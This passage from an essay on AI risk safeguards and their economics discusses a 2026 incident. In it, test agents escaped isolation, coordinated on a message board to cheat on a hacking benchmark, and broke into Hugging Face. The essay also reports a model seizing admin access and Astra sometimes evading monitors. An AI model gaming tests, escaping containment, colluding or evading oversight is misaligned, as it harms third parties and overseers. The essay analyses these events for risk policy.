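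Anthropic also concluded that the same model fell short of its threshold for new weapons. It added protections against those too, although the threshold did not require it to. Testers can conclude much more easily that a model has not reached a threshold like this than that it has. They can point to one step the model cannot manage, but they would need evidence about nearly every step to show that it has reached the threshold, and nobody can ethically carry out the whole process. A developer that waits for proof may therefore add protections too late.

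"Cannot rule out" is also a vague standard for spending money. In the invented example, suppose the chance of an attack is 5% a year if the model has reached the threshold and 0.2% if it has not. The director's average estimate passes the break-even probability of 1% once she thinks there is a one in six chance that the model has reached it. She should therefore pay for the monitoring if her testers mean that they cannot rule out a one in three chance, but not if they mean one in a hundred, so she needs to ask them which they mean.

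Biology is also the easiest case for a trigger. Hong and colleagues could design their tasks only because someone had already described the work, and nobody could run a similar trial for an unspecified pathway.

### Cyber: the test that OpenAI was not monitoring

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software. It gave them ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems, and ran many copies of each model as agents, which work through a task by themselves. The agents were supposed to stay in isolated environments, but some got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also broke into some of OpenAI's research systems, though nobody had told them to attack either company.

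*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices, at OpenAI's request, by two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. About 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), the agents had found a way to produce the answers within four hours, without solving the problems. They spent most of their later effort making the cheating look legitimate, and their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scoring worked.

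The attack had no effect on the agents' scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents had read about a check that OpenAI's version of the scoring did not include. Some agents saw that the attack was wrong and refused to take part. Others had doubts but carried on when another agent told them to go ahead.

This was a fully unspecified pathway. OpenAI had listed cyberattacks as a danger since 2023, and its threat model mentioned an attack on OpenAI itself. But if a security team had warned in June that hundreds of agents would attack another company to cheat on an exam, it would have had trouble being taken seriously. One of the investigators titled an essay on the case *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. If OpenAI had waited for a description of this attack before paying for a defence, it would have paid only after the attack was over.

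#### Why the monitoring was off

OpenAI already had a system that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used the system on many training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on these tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

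Before the attack, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous. That makes sense on a limited budget if the estimates of danger are good. When no one can specify how an attack would happen, those estimates are often poor, so the money may go to the wrong place. The director would make the same mistake if she monitored only the models her staff already feared.

OpenAI's capability thresholds did not correct the mistake. Its framework requires safeguards before release for a model rated "High", and also during development for a model rated "Critical". OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, as High. But most of the attack came from a research model of similar size that OpenAI never meant to release, so a requirement triggered by release could not protect anyone from it.

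Capability thresholds also create a danger, because someone has to test what a model can do with its safeguards reduced. OpenAI later found that restoring the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make a model over a hundred times less likely to attack the systems around it. But a test with those restraints in place might underestimate what the model can do without them. A developer can avoid this trade-off by leaving the model unrestrained while monitoring it closely and isolating it well.

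#### The warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop the attack even without the monitoring. The dates come from OpenAI, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent use the message board, and saw agents reach the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not learn how serious this was |
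| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the board | On-call staff decided that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents knocked out a shared service | Security staff repaired and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed |
| 8–13 July | Agents rebuilt the board and attacked Hugging Face | Nothing, because it did not know |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
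| 19–21 July | Another alert led staff to the agents | It stopped the tests, told Hugging Face and announced its role |

A near miss is useful as a trigger only if somebody has the job of acting on it. The May and June warnings were the kind of evidence the director hopes to get from monitoring, but the people who received them either thought a test was faulty or did not have all the information. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor quoted by Ramesh (2026) in *When the sandbox won't hold*, thinks OpenAI relied too much on a single assessment at the start. In his view, staff should reassess a long task whenever the model gains a new ability or tool.

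OpenAI accepts that it should have responded to some of these signals earlier, and says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That claim is plausible, but the company already knew about the incident when it improved the monitoring. The outside investigators could not check the claim because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and covered only 7–13 July.

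Anthropic and Meta had similar problems. Axios reports that both said in the following weeks that their models had broken into real systems during testing. The precautions were not excessive in this case. OpenAI had already built the monitoring, and it later estimated that extending it to these tests would have used roughly a fifth of the tests' computing.

### Astra: a threshold reached within a month

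Less than three weeks after OpenAI announced its part in the attack, a different model triggered Critical, the company's highest cyber threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had reached that level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model whenever it used tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the slowdown.

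On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed its two-week training pause and announced that it now required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for any model at least as capable as Sol. On 28 August, it restarted a large run it had put on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

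The doubt on 7 August was therefore justified, and OpenAI resolved it in 25 days. In biology, Anthropic was still describing ambiguity nine months after it acted. Biology took longer partly because testers can let a model attack a real browser on an isolated computer and see whether it succeeds, but they can't let a model help a beginner make a real weapon. Capability thresholds are more useful where people can safely test the dangerous act.

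OpenAI says Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack. But Axios reports that on 19 July another model from the same family gave itself administrator access to OpenAI's systems during a separate test, using material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI therefore had a reason to worry about these models before it finished the tests that led to the August announcement.

#### What the trigger achieved

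The threshold led OpenAI to delay a valuable product although nobody had described a particular attack. OpenAI needed to identify only two broad routes to harm: a malicious person using Astra, and Astra acting without permission. This is strong evidence for capability triggers.

This is weaker evidence that OpenAI chose the right safeguards, because the company set the threshold, judged the results and decided when the protections were good enough. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, two days after confirming that the model was at the Critical level. It had promised to work with government agencies and outside safety groups on testing, but it still made the decision itself.

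OpenAI's test results are encouraging. Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also added tempting targets near the hardest ExploitGym problems. Sol went after those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. But OpenAI had designed this test after studying the July attack.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol could, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI says that these were artificial tests and that Astra breaks security rules less often than Sol overall. Even so, a developer that buys monitoring because a model is more capable may find it works less well on that model. If coverage in the invented example fell from 40% to 25%, the break-even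 probability would rise from 1% to 1.6%.

#### The cost to defenders

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) points out that the limits also prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to repair their systems. This is the best argument that OpenAI was too cautious. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work. OpenAI said it expected more friction than it ultimately wanted, and that its checks might interrupt tasks with no obvious connection to security.

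A flaw that a defender could have repaired in September may still be open when an attacker finds it in December. To judge whether the restrictions prevented more harm than they caused, someone would need to estimate how many such flaws there were. The release delay is easier to defend because it lasted only weeks and the model turned out to be as capable as OpenAI had feared.

#### Ending a pause

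A trigger should also specify when work can restart. In an earlier case, OpenAI stopped using a model internally after the model got round its isolation, then restored access weeks later with new monitoring. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* (2026) argues that OpenAI restored access without a formal standard for what counted as safe enough. The essay describes a proposal by Alaga and Schuett to set a higher bar for resuming work than for stopping it, but notes that they don't specify what would be adequate for each capability.

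OpenAI soon had to stop again, pausing training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Its monitors had caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI had let work continue after agents reached the internet without permission in the spring, but this time it stopped all comparable work until it had investigated and closed the gap.

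That is the best evidence so far that the compulsory monitoring was worth having. But it is only one incident, of a kind OpenAI had learned to look for. It also showed that the improved isolation could still fail, and OpenAI does not claim its isolated environments cannot be breached.

#### Rewriting the framework

In August OpenAI also said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that most of the document dated from 2023, and that models were now reaching critical levels that had been only hypothetical when it was written. The company described the new measures as part of a general tightening, not simply a reaction to the attack.

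The change was gradual. In late September, OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases and said it was still working on a framework to codify them. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, use by staff and public release. According to EconoTimes, a model must now pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next. The safeguards no longer depend on a plan to release the model, which closes the gap that mattered in July. But OpenAI was still rating new models by the old levels in November, when it rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology.

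It is also unclear who was looking after the framework that summer. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### An outside score for the frameworks

Outsiders can at least check what the developers have promised. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for SaferAI, which researches AI risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria based on standards from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each company and criterion, they published a score, quotations from the framework, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

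The median score was 18%. Anthropic had the highest, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. A company that copied the best practice among the twelve companies on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

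Most of the companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. They tended to list familiar dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, without saying how they would find others. For unspecified pathways, this is the most important weakness. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents found a new route to a familiar danger, which a good search for unknown risks might have caught.

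All twelve also scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. The finance director would have the same problem if her staff promised to act on any "serious" chance of attack but had never agreed on the 1% threshold.

The scores reflect whether a framework contained a commitment, not how good the commitment was, so a score of 18% is not a measure of how safe a company is. Scoring also involves judgement, and a company may do more or less than it promises in writing. OpenAI did both, because it was already monitoring much of its internal work, but none of that monitoring ran on the tests that went wrong. Stelling and colleagues also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

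Several of the frameworks have changed since the study. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026 and made many of its promises less firm. OpenAI published its second framework in May and then began to rewrite the first. The scores therefore describe the frameworks as they stood in late 2025, and new scores could be higher or lower.

### Promises that weakened as they came due

Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments between versions without clearly explaining why. Two months later, the highest-scoring company made the largest such change, but it explained why.

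Anthropic's original policy described its early safety levels in detail but left the later ones mostly blank. Anthropic expected to fill them in when it knew more about stronger models. By early 2026 it was approaching those levels and found that it might not be able to meet their requirements alone. One example was protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers, which RAND had judged "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

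Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to reach, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Instead, it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry and set itself public, nonbinding goals that it will grade openly. It attributes this change to ambiguous evidence, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that no single company could meet.

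This is a fair defence of dropping a promise that Anthropic could not keep alone, but it is less convincing for goals the company could meet by itself, such as keeping central records of its important AI development work. A binding promise is most useful when it has become hard to keep, which is also when a company has the strongest reason to turn it into a goal. Stelling and colleagues noticed a related danger in frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors, because all the companies could lower their standards together.

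OpenAI's record is more mixed. It began rewriting its framework in the same month that a model first seemed to reach the Critical level, which could look like an attempt to avoid an inconvenient rule. But it followed the old rule while it assessed Astra, and in practice its safeguards became stricter. In November it said it had held back other models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when they needed more time to meet its safety standards.

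Stelling and colleagues suggest publishing a log of each change and the reasons for it, so that outsiders can tell whether the change is an improvement or a retreat. The director could add a rule that any change weakening a trigger applies only to models the developer hasn't started training. She should also describe the safeguard and estimate its price when she sets the trigger, as Anthropic did for its biology safeguards in 2023. Otherwise, the developer may not find out that it can't afford the monitoring, or doesn't know how to build it, until a model has reached the threshold.

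## When one developer pays and everyone benefits

So far the finance director has counted society's $500bn loss as the developer's own, but its shareholders would bear much less. A court might blame the attacker, victims might be unable to show which model he used, and a company can't pay out more than it owns. Suppose that in the invented example a successful attack would cost the developer only $10bn in lawsuits, repairs and lost customers.

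The monitoring is worth its $2bn to society if the chance of an attack is above 1% a year. By the same formula, it is worth $2bn to the developer only if the chance is above 2 / (0.4 × 10), or 50%. At a 3% chance, the monitoring would save society an expected $6bn a year and the developer $120m. Even the $0.5bn version would pay for itself for the developer only above 20%. At a 3% chance, a director who considered only her shareholders would therefore refuse a safeguard whose expected benefit to society is three times its price. Better evidence about the attack would probably not change her mind, because nobody on her staff thinks the chance is near 50%.

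### When protection depends on a rival

A careless rival can weaken the developer's incentive further. In 1988 a bomb in a suitcase destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie. Someone had checked the suitcase in at Malta, and it passed through Frankfurt and London without inspection. An airline that screens every bag it checks in can still lose a plane to a bag from another airline, so it has less reason to screen.

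Kunreuther and Heal (2002) model this problem in *Interdependent Security* with two firms, each of which can protect itself at a cost c. An unprotected firm has a probability p of suffering a loss L from an attack through its own operations. Protection eliminates that risk but does not reduce q, the probability that harm arrives through an unprotected rival. A second attack adds nothing to the loss.

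If the rival protects itself, an unprotected firm expects to lose pL, so protection is worth buying if its cost, c, is below pL. If the rival does not protect itself, the firm expects to lose c + qL with protection and pL + (1 − p)qL without it. Protection is then worth buying only if c is below p(1 − q)L. This limit is lower because the firm's money is wasted whenever harm would have come through the rival anyway.

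Take two AI developers with a p of 10%, a q of 20% and an L of $25bn. (These numbers are also invented, and separate from the monitoring example.) The limits are $2.5bn if the rival protects itself and $2.0bn if it does not. At a cost of $2.2bn, each firm's expected loss in billions of dollars, including the price of protection, is:

| | Rival protects itself | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Firm protects itself | 2.2 | 7.2 |
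| Firm does not | 2.5 | 7.0 |

Each firm does best by copying the other, so either both protect themselves or neither does. If neither does, each expects to lose $7.0bn instead of the $2.2bn it would expect to lose if both did, and neither can reduce its expected loss by acting alone.

If protection costs $4bn, each firm is better off without it whatever the other does, although both would rather pay $4bn than lose $7.0bn. This prisoner's dilemma is harder to solve than the $2.2bn case, where a believable promise is enough because each firm wants to keep its promise if the other does. At $4bn each firm has a reason to cheat, so someone has to enforce the agreement. Voluntary agreements between AI developers are therefore more likely to work for cheap safeguards than for expensive ones.

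The number of rivals can matter even more. A bomb in a bag destroys only one plane, so more airlines do not make the problem much worse, but a computer virus can spread from one unprotected machine to a whole network. If harm from AI spreads like a virus, a firm with eleven unprotected rivals would pay only about $0.2bn to protect itself, compared with $2.0bn if it had one unprotected rival. A stolen model that criminals can use against anyone seems closer to the virus.

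### Agreeing about a danger nobody can describe

Kunreuther and Heal assume that both firms know all the costs and probabilities. Firms will probably disagree about these when nobody can describe the attack. Suppose one developer thinks p is 10% and the other thinks it is 8%. The second would pay no more than $2.0bn even if the first protected itself, so it refuses to pay $2.2bn. The first expects this and refuses too, so a disagreement of two percentage points leaves both unprotected even though both take the danger seriously.

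They would also struggle to check on each other. An airline could ask an inspector to test a rival's scanners with a dummy bomb, but nobody can run such a test with an attack that cannot yet be described. A rival might buy a cheap system that catches only familiar attacks and call it monitoring. If protection costs $2.2bn, a developer that thinks p is 10% should still protect itself if it sees at least a 40% chance that its rival's protection works. At $2.4bn, it would need to see at least an 80% chance. An outside tester could provide some of that confidence by trying the same secret classes of attack on both companies.

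One firm can sometimes lead others to adopt a safeguard. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends the model to firms that differ and works out when a change by some firms leads the rest to follow. Suppose monitoring brings one developer an extra $0.3bn a year because customers and recruits like it. Its net cost falls to $1.9bn, so it buys the monitoring regardless of what its rival does. Once the first developer is protected, the rival is willing to pay up to $2.5bn, so it buys the monitoring too.

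Amodei hopes for something similar, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in believing this, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. That is weaker evidence that competition would spread a $2bn safeguard, because publishing a framework costs very little.

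### Attackers who choose the weakest target

The basic model also treats p and q as fixed, but a real attacker can study the defences and attack where they are weakest. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) models a defender with several places to protect and an attacker who sees the defences before choosing one. Guarding one place makes an attack on the others more likely. A place can be "too secure" if attackers who avoid it go somewhere more valuable that the defender can't protect well.

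Monitoring could similarly drive a criminal to a rival's model. The developer would avoid the lawsuits, but society would gain nothing if the attack succeeded anyway. The developer's own calculation omits most of the benefit of stopping an attack, but includes the benefit of diverting one, which society should not count.

Bier finds that one central authority should decide where the money goes, because separate defenders ignore the attacks their defenses divert to others. But real central authorities can also allocate money badly. The US Congress guaranteed every state 0.75% of a terrorism preparedness fund, and Wyoming received more per person than New York.

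Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, describes the dilemma of a defender who knows which of her sites are weak. Extra guards at a weak site reduce the damage from an attack there, but they may also show attackers that it is weak. In Bier's model a defender does better to announce her defences, but the attackers already know how weak each site is.

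In another article that year, the same political scientist, Robert Powell, compared guarding individual sites with border security and intelligence work, which can protect all of them. An attacker wants the best target available, so extra protection for one site helps only until a different site becomes more attractive. After that, the defender has to strengthen several sites at once, and measures that protect every site start to look cheaper.

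Suppose an attacker will strike one of ten targets, each worth $100bn. Spending $1bn on a target halves the chance that an attack on it succeeds. If the defender guards one target, the attacker picks another and the money is wasted. If she guards all ten, she spends $10bn and saves an expected $50bn, or $5 for every dollar. A general defence that costs $2bn and stops 20% of attacks on any target saves an expected $20bn, or $10 for every dollar. The general defence is better value only if there are more than five targets.

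If one target is worth far more than the rest, the defender should usually guard it first. Haphuriwat and Bier (2011) applied this kind of comparison to important sites in Wisconsin in *Trade-offs between target hardening and overarching protection*, and found that the best division of the budget was sometimes much better than the actual one. They had a list of sites, but a defender facing an unspecified attack pathway can't complete such a list, and the attacker may choose something that isn't on it. This is a strong argument for general safeguards.

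It supports the monitoring less than it first seems to. The monitoring can catch many kinds of attack, but it protects only one developer's models. A criminal who can choose between six companies can go to another one, so the monitoring is like a guard at one site. It would be more like border security if every developer with a comparable model had it. General defences also need to account for attackers' reactions. Zhuang and Bier (2007) criticise "all-hazards" planning, which tries to prepare for terrorism and natural disasters together, because it does not explicitly consider how terrorists will respond.

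### Anthropic's collective action argument

Until February 2026, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. When it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic explained that the total risk depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

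Kunreuther and Heal's model supports part of this argument. In the example with two firms, a careless rival lowers the most a developer should pay for a safeguard from $2.5bn to $2.0bn. This excuses the developer from buying a $2.2bn safeguard, but not a $1bn one. The excuse is much stronger if there are many careless rivals and harm spreads like a virus. It is also stronger for a pause, because the developer may lose customers to its rivals while it waits, a loss the model leaves out.

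Anthropic's example of something it could not do alone was stopping the most capable state hackers, which RAND calls security level 5. But its new recommendations for the industry are closer to level 4, even for AI that can automate research. Level 4 may also be too expensive for one company, but the difficulty of level 5 doesn't show that.

Critics see the change as a company dropping a binding promise when competition made it inconvenient. Any developer can use the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will stop. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for a slowdown.

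Anthropic's defenders can reply that promising to stop even if its rivals did not might have made the world less safe, and that the company has retained some promises that depend on what its rivals do. If it has a highly capable model and a clear lead, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it promises to match or exceed their protections, delaying if necessary to do so. When a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report.

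Conditional promises make sense when each firm would protect itself if the others did. But Anthropic's promises require clear or strong evidence about competitors, and it admits that it will often lack the information. If every developer waited for strong evidence about the rest, they could all remain unprotected even though they would all prefer protection. Not every safeguard should depend on what rivals do, either. A company that monitors its own tests, for example, reduces the chance that its models will attack someone, whether or not its rivals do the same.

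### Making the developer count society's loss

If the developer had to pay the whole $500bn, its private break-even probability would fall from 50% to 1%. Liability particularly suits unspecified pathways because nobody has to describe the attack in advance. The developer knows its model best and can choose its own safeguards. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, prefers product liability to an approval process. From 9 December 2026, European rules treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so a victim doesn't have to prove carelessness.

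But a developer worth $100bn can't pay $500bn, so its break-even probability would be 5%. If victims could trace only half of attacks to the right company, the break-even probability would be 10%. Tracing them may be difficult. Investigators needed months of forensic work to identify the bag that destroyed flight 103, and an AI attack might involve several companies' models. The European rules also generally let a producer escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, which might excuse a developer after an attack of a kind nobody had described.

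Compulsory insurance could make more money available for victims, but Kunreuther and Heal point out that separate insurers would not solve the whole problem. In the two-firm example, an insurer that covered one developer would cut its premium by only $2.0bn if it bought protection, because harm could still arrive through the rival. An insurer that covered both could require both to buy protection and cut each premium by $2.5bn. Either insurer would still have to price the risk of an attack that nobody can describe.

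#### Standards and fines

A mandatory standard also applies to the careless rival. In the two-firm example, a fine of slightly more than $0.2bn for going without protection would make each firm pay the $2.2bn whatever the other did, so neither would be fined. Getting a developer to pay for the monitoring would take a much larger fine, more than $1.88bn a year at a 3% chance of attack, because so little of the loss falls on the developer.

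A regulator also has to define what counts as monitoring. If the official test covers only known attacks, developers will buy whatever passes it most cheaply. A standard could instead require good results against attacks the monitoring's designers have not seen. It should probably not require every developer to use the same system, because an attack that beat one developer's monitoring would then beat everyone's.

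#### Agreements between developers

Developers could agree on joint thresholds themselves. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an airline association could require its members to screen their bags and to refuse bags transferred from airlines that don't. AI developers have no similar transfers to refuse, but cloud companies could perhaps refuse to rent computers to a developer that ignored an agreed threshold.

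The leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. VandeHei and Allen (2026) observe in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that by early December there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. OpenAI's proposed limits on how capable AI may become would also be joint thresholds if other companies accepted them and someone could enforce them.

Competition law is another obstacle, because companies that agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were free to slow down and should stop asking for an exemption from antitrust law. This is good advice if each company would slow down once it trusted the others to do so. But if each would gain by cheating, they need penalties as well as trust. Competition authorities dislike private agreements between rivals to punish one another.

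#### Public money

Taxpayers could pay for the monitoring, since they would get most of the benefit. At a 3% chance of attack, a subsidy of $1.88bn a year would reduce the developer's share of the cost to what the monitoring is worth to the developer. The subsidy would have the same effect on the developer's choice as the fine, but the government would actually have to spend the money. The developer would also have a reason to exaggerate its costs.

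Public money is most useful for protection that no single company has much reason to buy, such as better hospital backups, or that needs the state's help, such as defending model weights against foreign intelligence agencies. It can also replace private spending. Kunreuther and Heal cite work on fire protection by Orszag and Stiglitz, which found that people tend to spend less on their own safety when the government spends more.

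### Proposals from the developers

The law that Amodei proposed on 30 November 2026 would require risk assessments, outside audits, evaluators working inside the companies, and the wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic will wait only 14 days on its own, which illustrates the problem that arises when one developer bears the burden of a safeguard that benefits everyone.

OpenAI published its proposal for shared limits the same day. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman said that week that there was "no path forward without regulation".

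Anthropic had already published a more detailed plan in June. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, developers would have to report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop developers from seeking out a lenient one. The government could fine companies for false statements and block risky models. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that a federal law override state laws only on the safety functions it covers.

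Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning an established company was seeking rules that would hurt its competitors. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, while the many businesses that make small custom models cannot. A $20m audit would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20bn a year, but half the revenue of one that earns $40m.

This is a strong objection to expensive audits and paperwork for small developers. It is weaker against monitoring, because a company's monitoring costs grow largely with how much computing it monitors. Anthropic also thinks regulators should try to spare smaller developers. But if the law exempts every small company, attackers can go to whichever one has a dangerous model and no safeguards. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that people can download and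 modify. A threshold based on what a model can do would exempt most custom models built for business use but still cover a small company that had built a dangerous one.

Anthropic's motives are harder to judge. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei's announcement. Investors may have expected the rules to hurt Anthropic's rivals, or they may have thought a short delay would do it little harm. We can't tell which from one morning's trading. Amodei has proposed that the government should be able to block training runs and releases, which could stop Anthropic's own models. The charge of regulatory capture would be much stronger if Anthropic supported only tests that its models already passed, or wanted a say in who graded them.
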